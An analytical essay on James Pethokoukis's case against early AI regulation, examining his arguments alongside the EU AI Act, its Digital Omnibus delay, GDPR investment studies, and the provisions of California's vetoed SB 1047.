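# James Pethokoukis on precautionary AI regulation: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and state AI laws

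## Precaution and Pethokoukis's case against early AI rules

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. In his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), he asks why the rich, fast-moving future that Americans expected in the 1960s never came, a theme he continues in his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*. In an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …* (2024), he answered briefly that the United States had stopped spending on research as it did in the 1960s and had begun to "regulate our economy as if regulation would have no impact on innovation." He calls people who welcome technological change and growth Up Wing, and people who distrust them Down Wing. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has applied this outlook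 to artificial intelligence, arguing that early rules based on feared harms hold back growth and innovation.

Pethokoukis opposes what is usually called the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The principle has a weak form and a strong form, which are quite different. The weak form is only that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. A government following it might require AI laboratories to report accidents even if it had no proof that a disaster was coming. Under the strong form, a developer may not go ahead until it has proved safety. The Harvard economist Jason Furman is referring to the strong form in *Regulating AI* when he describes the European approach as supporting the delay of AI until someone proves it absolutely safe. This is Furman's interpretation, and the EU AI Act does not use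 those words.

Furman prefers cost-benefit analysis, which requires a regulator to count both the harm AI may do and the harm of getting AI later, such as cancer deaths from slower drug discovery or road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented. Permissionless innovation is a default under which people may try new technology freely and the law responds to demonstrated harms. Cost-benefit analysis has no such default and could recommend a strict rule if the rule's benefits outweighed its harms. Furman warns that "permissioned innovation" would slow progress, yet he still wants existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to oversee AI in their own fields. Pethokoukis's conclusions are closest to permissionless innovation, though he mostly argues for them by pointing to the harm early rules could do.

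### The argument of spring 2024

Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, set out the general case in spring 2024. It has four premises.

1. Rules on new technology carry large costs that lawmakers do not see when they pass them.
2. Governments seldom repeal or repair bad rules, even once the costs are obvious.
3. Washington regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, and the result was excellent.
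4. Regulators cannot foresee the uses people will find for AI, so rules written now will shut some of them out.

Pethokoukis's main example of the hidden drawbacks of precaution is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He cites the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, where construction began in 1967 and biologists found an endangered fish, the snail darter, in 1973. The dam was not completed until 1979, a delay he attributes to NEPA. He also cites delays to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and a complaint from the futurist Herman Kahn that hardly any new energy project of the time had escaped them.

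The dam is a shaky example of NEPA's effects. On Klein's programme that May, Pethokoukis himself linked the snail darter to the Endangered Species Act, the law under which the Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978. NEPA requires a study, while the Endangered Species Act forbids certain harms outright. Congress then exempted the dam in 1979, so lawmakers undid this mistake, if it was one, fairly quickly. None of this refutes the wider claim about NEPA. Klein, a liberal who was then writing a book on why America finds it so hard to build, agreed that the environmental laws of the 1970s taken together had made building harder.

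Pethokoukis points out that NEPA's drawbacks were visible almost from the start, yet half a century later, after efforts by both the Trump and Biden administrations, reformers were still making only small changes to it. His case against early AI rules depends on the difficulty of repeal more than his brief treatment of it suggests, because if governments could easily correct a bad AI law, passing one early would be a small error.

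Pethokoukis's success story is the internet, and he quotes Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, who observes that America never set up a "Federal Computer Commission" and relied on existing laws and agencies. Congress also passed Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the Supreme Court gave online speech strong protection under the First Amendment. Pethokoukis takes this point from Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, and calls it a really good one. Generative AI has no equivalent shield. The 1990s record therefore supports granting AI companies some immunity at least as well as it supports leaving them alone, because Congress and the courts partly built the legal regime behind the internet's success.

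The premise about foresight also comes from Goldman. He says regulators in the mid-1990s could not predict what the internet would become, often admitted it, and held back. If they had written their guesses into law, he argues, most of what followed could not have happened. He says regulators of generative AI, by contrast, are intervening immediately, based on their "unenlightened 2020s conceptions" of it.

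### Two loops

Goldman offers four reasons why AI faces so much more hostility than the internet did. Decades of films and books had taught the public to fear AI, but not the internet. Generative AI became popular during the "techlash", when public opinion had turned against technology companies. Politics has become so partisan that any new publishing tool draws accusations of bias from every side. Large companies already dominate generative AI and may welcome regulation that entrenches them, whereas the early internet had no such incumbents. Pethokoukis agrees with all four ("Check, check, check, and check").

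From there Goldman predicts a loop. Regulators impose rules, some made out of ignorance, some meant to censor and some partisan. Big companies can bear the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so the industry consolidates into a few large firms. Less competition means less innovation, higher prices and fewer choices for consumers. The surviving firms are so powerful that regulators feel pressure to intervene again, which raises costs further and drives out more small firms.

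This is a forecast, and Pethokoukis gives no figures for what AI companies spend on compliance. Its first step also depends on how lawmakers draft the rules. A law that covers only the most expensive models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, puts little burden on a start-up. The worry about consolidation extends beyond the political right. One of the six principles proposed by Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, is that regulation should not shield incumbents from competition, and he cites medieval guilds and the laws that require hospitals to obtain a certificate of need. The claim that incumbents want regulation is less certain. Thierer told Pethokoukis in May 2024 that OpenAI had tried to use regulation against its competitors, but he also said that more and more companies were turning against the proposals as they read the details and worked out the cost.

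Pethokoukis adds a loop of his own to Goldman's, from *The Conservative Futurist*. In the 1960s, popular culture offered hopeful pictures of the future, but gloomier ones gradually crowded them out. Productivity growth fell around the same time, in what he calls the Great Downshift. He argues that bad stories and ideas lead to bad policy, which leads to weak growth, which makes people readier to believe bad stories. Goldman's loop works through the structure of an industry, while this one works through public mood and would explain why voters ask for restrictive rules in the first place.

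The cultural half is hard to date. Pethokoukis lists *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the optimistic works, although its computer kills most of the crew, and *Planet of the Apes* among the cynical ones, but both films came out in 1968. The economic half has met a more serious challenge. On The Ezra Klein Show, Pethokoukis estimated that if the post-war pace of growth had continued, a $25 trillion economy might be two or three times as large and a median family earning $80,000 might be earning $150,000. Klein asked why, if American policy mistakes in the 1970s cost that much, no other rich country had avoided them and pulled ahead. France, for example, built far more nuclear power but does not have limitless cheap energy.

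Pethokoukis replied that other countries had made different mistakes, and that some causes, such as research becoming harder and more expensive, had slowed every country down. According to *Accelerating to Where?*, The New Atlantis' review of the book, he also acknowledges in the book that many of the factors were beyond anyone's control. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes regulation only one of several causes, with an effect of unknown size, so the $150,000 figure cannot be treated as the cost of over-regulation.

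### Rivalry and the uses of delay

The spring essay contains little about China. Pethokoukis introduces the rivalry premise a few weeks later in an interview, *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, with what he calls an amateurish thought experiment. He imagines that Tencent or Alibaba had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and that the Chinese were two or three years ahead. He thinks the shock would have been bigger than Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and that nobody would be discussing job losses or *The Terminator* while Washington asked who was to blame. Thierer said he had borrowed the Sputnik line for his testimony to a House committee the month before. Two years later, while Washington waited for an executive order on AI safety, Pethokoukis (2026) repeated the thought experiment in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy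 in Washington*, adding DeepSeek to the list of companies.

The thought experiment illustrates the stakes well, but it does not show that any particular rule would cause the feared result, which is the step critics dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets there first, but argues that safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The economics newsletter Noahpinion takes a position in between, arguing that China and the United States share an interest in strict safeguards against catastrophe and that China is more likely to cooperate if America is comfortably ahead. On that view, a lead is worth having partly because it makes common rules possible.

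In the same interview Pethokoukis found something to like in a Congress that could not pass laws. While the legislators were stuck, he said, the technology would keep evolving, more money would go in, more uses would appear, and "the downsides of screwing up the regulation" would become more obvious. Thierer agreed. Technology running ahead of the law is commonly called the pacing problem, and he prefers to call it a pacing benefit, since it gives the technology a chance to "prove itself a little bit". That phrase is Thierer's, but the spring essay ends on the same hope, that AI progress will "wildly outpace" regulation. (Thierer added that state legislatures were not waiting for Congress.)

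Delay does produce information, but about dangers as well as uses, and by 2026 some of that had arrived. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed Vice President Vance enough that he called in the heads of the AI companies to ask about small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. The administration, which had promised to clear the way for AI, was now weighing formal oversight. Pethokoukis thought it no longer mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's powers, because the debate had already shifted. He responded "Yikes" to the idea of FDA-style approval for the most advanced models.

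The title of that piece distinguishes a permission slip from a report card. A permission slip is the strong form of precaution, under which no model can be released without approval. With a report card, the public learns what a model can do but nothing is blocked, so someone who accepts only the weak form of precaution could be content with it. Pethokoukis's objection in 2026 is therefore to requiring approval in advance, which many possible AI rules would not do.

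### Harm that cannot be undone

In one of the first replies to the spring 2024 essay, a reader commented beneath it that "death by paperclip maximizer" was a good reason to treat AI differently from the internet. The phrase refers to a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. Nobody was saying that the models of 2024 could do this, but the reader's concern was that without early action, people might not catch dangerous later models in time. A badly regulated or under-regulated internet could be repaired afterwards, but extinction would be permanent.

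The Stanford economist Chad Jones states the objection more exactly in his paper "The AI Dilemma". In *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! essay of early 2025, Pethokoukis reported Jones's finding that people who care a lot about risk, as most do, should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a gamble with extinction. A simpler calculation than Jones's model shows why. Let *u*₀ be the value of life now, *u*₁ its value after an AI boom, and *p* the chance that the boom ends in extinction, which has a value of zero. The gamble is worth taking only if (1 − *p*)*u*₁ is greater than *u*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *u*₀/*u*₁. Each extra dollar improves a life less than the one before, so *u*₁ may have a ceiling. If unlimited money could make life at most 10 percent better than it is today, no boom would justify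 a risk above about 9 percent. Jones allows an exception if AI would help people live longer, because extra years of life weigh directly against lives lost.

Pethokoukis discusses this in a paragraph in parentheses. He bases his own answer on another paper, "Existential Risk and Growth", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford. They argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk. First, a society that moves quickly spends less time in each dangerous phase, which Pethokoukis compares to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. Second, a richer society is willing to pay more for safety, so existential risk rises with development at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution have done.

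The ladder argument depends on whether the danger from AI builds up over time or with each advance. If the risk is 1 percent a year during a dangerous phase, it adds up to about 18 percent over twenty years but only about 5 percent over five, so speed helps a great deal. If instead each more powerful system brings a 1 percent chance of disaster when it is built, ten steps carry a risk of nearly 10 percent at any speed, and a higher one if haste makes each step more dangerous. Pethokoukis's example, early nuclear weapons with poor safety controls, is of the first type. Losing control of a newly trained system looks more like the second. Pethokoukis reports that Aschenbrenner himself, in the long analysis that made his name, warned that racing through an "intelligence explosion" under international competition would create extreme risks.

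The argument from wealth says risk falls in the later stage because rich societies spend on safety and adopt rules, so it depends on someone adopting those rules in time. Pethokoukis partly accepts this. He writes that rich nations can solve problems as they happen, "assuming adequate governance", and he lists policies he finds in Aschenbrenner, including tighter security at AI laboratories and a nonproliferation regime for the technology. He also borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that people who insist on knowing the outcome of every step before they take it will never take one. This is a good reply to the strong form of precaution but is less effective against the weak form. Solving problems as they happen also assumes that the first serious one leaves people able to respond.

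In the spring 2024 essay, Pethokoukis counts the harm done by rules but not the harm of regulating too late. He does weigh extinction in the 2025 essay, but he ends with the thought that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all" and doesn't estimate the harm a late rule might cause. Furman's cost-benefit test would need estimates for both early and late rules. Pethokoukis also doesn't address how similar the two worries are. He worries about early rules largely because nobody repeals them, and the worry about late rules is that nobody can reverse the harm. The Tellico Dam did eventually open, however, which suggests that the effects of a rule can sometimes be reversed.

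Some people agree that AI's future is uncertain but conclude that governments should act now rather than wait. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a long paper from the think tank RAND that advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which course is best. Its recommendations include tools for verifying international agreements, emergency plans and regulatory expertise. An essay announced by LawAI, a legal research group, calls the case for preserving options "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. These proposals don't require developers to prove that their products are safe, but they do require governments to begin before harm is visible, which partly contradicts the hope that slow lawmaking is a good thing.

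Whether the internet is a good comparison depends on what one expects AI to be. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology that is still a tool. If they are right, the 1990s are a fair guide. But Pethokoukis's premise about rivalry with China weakens the comparison. A Chinese lead would be the calamity he describes only if AI confers far more power than ordinary technologies do, and the more power it confers, the less we can learn about its dangers from the history of websites. He can hold moderate versions of both premises, but strong versions are difficult to reconcile.

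### His position in autumn 2026

That tension grew in the autumn, when people in the industry began to issue warnings too. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on September 3 the Vermont senator announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from his office, an agency would monitor frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Less than two weeks later, Foster's *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (2026) covered an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was advancing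 at an unsafe pace. The Week's *Saturday Wrap* (2026) described executives at OpenAI and other firms also calling for a slowdown.

Pethokoukis did not change his position with them. On September 15 AEI published his *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*, whose title states the rivalry premise (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level). AEI has no single position on this. A day later it published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, which argues that if America is considering a pause, it should secure reciprocal restraint from China. On September 21 Pethokoukis (2026) followed with a short post, *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*. The abundance movement is the mostly liberal campaign to make building easier, and its best-known statement is the book Klein published with Derek Thompson in 2025, so the panic he describes had reached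 people he might have counted as allies. He traces the calls for a permanent ban to an "aversion to the risk and disruption" of market-driven technology, found across the political spectrum, and considers them "inevitable". This explanation by temperament fits Sanders more easily than Amodei, who runs one of the companies causing the disruption.

Pethokoukis (2026) had made the same diagnosis more fiercely in the summer, in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*. He treats ordinary complaints about data centres' use of power, land and water as sincere, but accuses professional activists of using them to attack the AI revolution. If AI is as powerful as its boosters expect, he writes, this may be "the final fight between Up Wing and Down Wing thinking."

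Pethokoukis's October essay, *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026), is the fullest current statement of his case. He cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI could one day destroy humanity, and likens the Sanders bill to the commandment against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In them, the scholar Hari Seldon predicts mathematically how a galactic civilisation will fall and recover, and the greater threat at each crisis is that frightened people will act rashly and spoil the recovery. Pethokoukis thinks America is in a similar crisis. Growth has been slow for two decades, people have come to think that one person's gain must be another's loss, and he fears what another decade or two of this would do to politics. He argues that advanced AI could speed up the economy even if it never exceeds human intelligence.

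The growth argument here is stronger than the one from 2024 because it covers the political harm of slow growth as well as the material harm. The analogy to Asimov's Foundation novels is less apt. Asimov's characters can keep their nerve because Seldon has already calculated what will happen. Pethokoukis says regulators lack that kind of foresight, and elsewhere he calls it impossible. Nobody has made such a calculation for AI. Even in the novels, the calculation fails in the second book, when a mutant called the Mule, whom Seldon had not predicted, conquers the Foundation.

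## The EU AI Act as a cost to growth

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was the world's first general law on AI. Pethokoukis's case against early rules implies that it will slow Europe's growth. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the Act's design to Europe's product-safety regime, under which the maker of a toy or a lift must document that the product meets certain standards before selling it. The Act applies this method to software and sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk.

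The Act bans the uses in its top tier, such as software that reads pupils' emotions in class. The second tier covers high-risk systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and credit, or built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, faces almost no new duties.

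Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties whatever people use the models for. They must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test for dangerous abilities, secure the model and report serious incidents. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* notes that the general-purpose duties were due to start on 2 August 2025, a year before the date first set for most high-risk systems.

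City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* cites fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, and predicts that American developers will delay releasing their models in Europe or withhold them. That maximum applies only to banned uses. The limit for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3 percent, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with €2 million in revenue would pay at most €60,000 for such a breach.

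### An AI tutor under the Act

In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher in the spring of 2028 who builds a simple tool over a weekend. Pupils take a quiz each week, and the tool sets them homework at their own level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are only used to steer a pupil's learning, so the tool is in the same class as software that marks final exams.

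Before a company can sell a tutor that grades pupils, it has to complete roughly these steps.

1. It identifies how the tutor could harm pupils, for example by marking down those who write in a second language, and reduces each risk to a level it can defend as acceptable.
2. It checks the training and test data for errors and bias.
3. It writes technical documentation and instructions for schools, builds in automatic logs, and makes sure a teacher can overrule a grade.
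4. It tests accuracy and security, and sets up a quality-management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and complaints.
5. It assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the tutor in an EU database.
6. After the launch, it monitors how the tutor performs and reports serious incidents.

The school must put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell pupils that it is using the system. A state school must also assess the system's effect on pupils' fundamental rights before first using it.

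Critics sometimes make this sound more like a licence than it is. Companies certify their own education software, so Godsoe is wrong to say that schools wanting AI tutors must deal with "notified bodies", the outside organisations that certify some products. No official has to approve the tutor, which makes the Act less strict than the FDA-style approval that Pethokoukis objects to. The company also doesn't have to prove that the tutor is absolutely safe, although Furman described the European approach that way.

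The steps still cost money. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that they would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, though the Act allows the very smallest firms a simplified version. A cost of €200,000 is €20 per school for a company serving 10,000 schools and €4,000 per school for one serving 50, and it would probably keep the teacher with one class from ever releasing the tool.

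### Pethokoukis on Europe

Pethokoukis has written little about the Act itself. When he interviewed Thierer in May 2024, he mentioned only that Europe was "passing some sort of act" on AI. Thierer, not Pethokoukis, called Europe "Exhibit A" for how worst-case thinking drives companies away. Pethokoukis said more in *Regulating AI: My Long-Read Q&A with Bronwyn Howell*, which AEI published on May 17, 2024. He said that technologists' guesses were guiding the push for guardrails and saw an "amazing absence of humility" in the people rushing to legislate. As a European example, he cited the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he said had unintended consequences for venture capital in smaller technology firms. He also worried that a country could pass an AI law, congratulate itself and be no safer.

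Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and is a nonresident fellow at AEI, said the Act's high-risk list describes the parts of society lawmakers want to protect and has little to do with how risky the software is. She thought the Act's targets, such as bias and deepfakes, came from an earlier generation of technology. She compared this to requiring a man with a flag to walk in front of a car, a rule designed for the dangers of runaway horses. She also called the reporting duties a "massive overhead" that only wealthy firms could afford.

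Sorting systems by use is easier to defend than Howell allows. The same language model can be used to write party invitations or to decide who passes an exam, and only the second use can do a pupil lasting harm. Her objection is stronger against the breadth of the categories, and Grimm's homework tool is a good example. She would rather wait for more information, and she cited a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny share of all uses. But that count leaves out harms nobody notices. If a biased AI tutor marked down a pupil's essay, the pupil would probably never find out about the bias.

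Pethokoukis raised with Howell an argument he had heard from supporters of regulation, that early guardrails could prevent a disaster and the severe backlash that would follow, and so allow more innovation in the long run. He answered, and Howell agreed, that this assumes regulators know what to guard against. That is a serious difficulty with frontier models, but it matters less for an AI tutor, since wrong and biased grades are familiar problems.

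### From duties to productivity

The growth argument is that the Act's duties raise compliance costs, which deter investors and new firms, so businesses and schools adopt AI more slowly and productivity suffers. The Commission's own estimates support the claim that the duties raise compliance costs, at least for small companies.

For the second link, Pethokoukis wrote in his spring 2024 essay that European privacy rules were "suppressing venture capital investment", but he named no study. The best-known study is *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. It compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018, using American deals to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals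 each week fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6 percent.

This is good evidence that a European technology law can deter investors, but the numbers probably overstate Europe's loss. Suppose each side had 100 deals and the law moved ten of Europe's to America. Europe would then have 90 deals and America 110, a relative shortfall of 18 percent, although Europe had lost only 10 percent of its deals. An American boom unrelated to the law would also inflate the estimate. The study also covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

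Other research on GDPR supports the same conclusion. AEI cites a 47.2 percent fall in the rate of new app development for Google's Play Store in Europe. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* describes work by Peukert and colleagues, who found that all suppliers of web technology lost business but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. This finding is the best support so far for Goldman's prediction that compliance costs lead to consolidation. Clifford Chance's *Unlocking growth*, a broader review of the past decade of European data regulation, calls the results "at best, mixed".

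The GDPR evidence applies only partly to the AI Act. GDPR took effect on a single day for almost every firm that handled Europeans' personal data, and it restricted the targeted advertising that many start-ups relied on. The AI Act's heavy duties cover listed uses, and a start-up that makes video-editing software has hardly any. Its extra duties for the largest general-purpose models fall mainly on rich companies, which is the reverse of what Goldman fears. The comparison is fair for a small firm selling high-risk software, since both laws impose fixed costs and leave investors unsure how regulators will interpret them. I expect the AI Act to affect such firms in the same direction, but over a much smaller part of the economy, and the 17.6 percent figure can't be applied to it.

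ECIPE's *Should the EU Pause Its AI Act?* describes how the Act could also reduce adoption of AI. Companies that cannot tell whether the rules will allow a product may never start developing it. Parts of the Act already affect products on sale. Techdirt reported that in August 2026 Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text to comply, apparently more broadly than the law required, and that many users were upset.

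Brookings (2026) interviewed economists who had surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries about generative AI and combined the results with government surveys of firms. They said the speed of adoption matters because American productivity has grown much faster than Europe's since the 1990s, and many earlier studies attribute this to America's quicker adoption of computers and software. If AI follows the same pattern, a law that slows adoption could hold back productivity growth even if its paperwork costs little.

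Buying new technology may not be enough to raise productivity. In *Why Europe failed to match America's tech boom*, a 2016 column for The Week, Pethokoukis cited the economist John Fernald, who observed that Europe invested heavily in computers in the 1990s but had no productivity boom. Fernald's explanation was that American workers change firms more readily and American companies open and close more readily, which spreads ideas. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe’s problems?* makes a similar point about AI, attributing slow deployment to employment-protection rules and barriers to entry and exit, none of which the AI Act created.

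No one has measured the whole chain for the Act. People often use a figure from ITIF's *EU Regulatory Hurdles Cost European Businesses About $176 Billion per Year* (2026) instead, which puts the annual cost at almost 1 percent of the EU's GDP. That figure combines environmental, human-rights and data rules and leaves out lost innovation, so it doesn't measure the cost of the AI Act or the full cost of regulation.

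### A gap older than the Act

Europe's economy trailed America's long before the EU regulated AI. According to Noahpinion's *Four thoughts on eurosclerosis*, European and American productivity were about equal in the mid-1990s and have diverged since. Kent Clark Center's *Europe's Lagging Tech Sector* quotes a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The report found that the gap in total GDP had grown from slightly more than 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. Part of the increase reflects America's faster population growth. The gap in GDP per person, adjusted for prices, is large but grew only from 31 percent to 34 percent over the same period, so most of it already existed in 2002.

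Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites research spending to argue that regulation is not the main cause. In 2003 Europe accounted for 22 percent of the world's high-tech research and development and the United States for 55 percent. By 2013, five years before GDPR took effect, the shares were 18 and 53 percent. European companies had concentrated on mid-tech industries such as cars. Bruegel adds that China regulates AI heavily and is close behind the United States. The dates are convincing, but the comparison with China is less convincing because China might be doing even better with lighter rules, and its controls on chatbot output are a different kind of burden from Europe's product-safety paperwork.

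A shortage of investment is a more likely cause. The Centre for European Reform (2024) says that Europe lacks deep, well-integrated capital markets, so too few investors will back a risky company long enough for it to grow, and that many firms struggle to hire people with digital skills. The Korea Times' *Europe's AI Dolce Vita?* adds energy policies that make large data centres prohibitively expensive and high taxes that drive away talent, though it also blames regulation. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, argue that bureaucracy holds start-ups back but that the AI rules are a separate matter. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, while Tamkivi invests in European start-ups and so has good reason to care about what slows them down.

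Pethokoukis himself gave much the same list in a 2016 column: scarce venture capital, inflexible labour markets, a home market divided by language, culture and regulation, and a public wary of entrepreneurs. He was writing two years before GDPR applied and eight before the AI Act, so his explanation of the original gap cannot depend on either law. The Act may still widen the gap. Draghi blames regulation too, and *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union* quotes his count of around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators of digital networks. A small firm that already struggles to raise money will feel a fixed compliance cost more than an American rival would, so the two explanations are partly complementary.

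### The Digital Omnibus

European lawmakers have since taken up some of these complaints. Draghi called for a suspension of the high-risk rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the draft Act's main author, saying that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act* (Heesen and Ekstrand, 2025) says the proposal followed intense pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration.

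Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025) reported that the proposal was leading companies to freeze their compliance work, since the rules might change and nobody knew whether the amendments would pass before the August 2026 deadline. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* explains that the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. They moved the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, the amendments also weakened some provisions.

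This is awkward for Pethokoukis's premise that governments seldom repair bad rules. NEPA has gone half a century with only small changes, while the EU amended its AI law within two years. But lawmakers acted before the high-risk duties applied, while companies were still preparing to comply, and rules usually get harder to change once they apply. They also postponed the main duties rather than repealing them, so Grimm's teacher would still face the full list of steps in the spring of 2028. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) had warned that a pause is no solution unless the EU also builds in ways to track the law's effects and adjust it.

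A few days after the Omnibus took effect, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *FP! Week In Review #43* that he had been "deeply skeptical" that government would do much to delay AI through regulation. His reasons included political polarisation, competition with China and the technology's potential benefits. He was writing mainly about Washington, but Europe's retreat fits his prediction. The retreat also makes early rules look less dangerous, because rules that governments keep postponing do less damage than enforced ones.

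The delay provides very little evidence about the Act's effect on growth. Lawmakers postponed the duties because businesses and politicians argued that they hurt competitiveness, before anyone had observed their effect. A rise in European AI adoption in 2027 would not prove the delay worked, since better models are raising adoption elsewhere too. A proper test, once the duties apply, would compare high-risk products such as grading software with similar products that are not on the Act's high-risk list, both in Europe and in countries without the Act. Even that could miss products that companies dropped years earlier because they expected the rules to arrive on time.

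## SB 1047 and safety duties for frontier developers

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have regulated the largest AI models according to the disasters they might cause, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates most systems according to what people use them for. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

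### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The examples below assume that $1 buys 10¹⁸ operations.

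| Developer | Operations | Cost | Inside the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a new model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes |
| A start-up trains a smaller model | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | No |
| A firm fine-tunes the laboratory's model for medical billing | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2 million | No |
| A firm retrains the laboratory's model heavily | 4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | Yes |

If computing prices halved, the laboratory's model would cost exactly $100 million and the bill would not cover it. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the thresholds for the number of computing operations, but it could not have lowered the dollar thresholds, which would have risen with inflation.

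The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

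Before training began, the bill would have required the developer to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and publish a safety plan. The plan had to cover how the developer would test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, and whether users could remove its safeguards. It also had to cover when the developer would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

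The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the laboratory in the table, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also award damages. The bill also protected employees who warned the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

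Wiener had weakened the bill in August to get it passed. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what was lost. The amendments dropped a new state agency to monitor compliance, the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and a rule that laboratories certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. The final text also required "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance" of safety. Véliz slightly overstates the loss of the power to sue early, since the attorney general could still act on an imminent threat.

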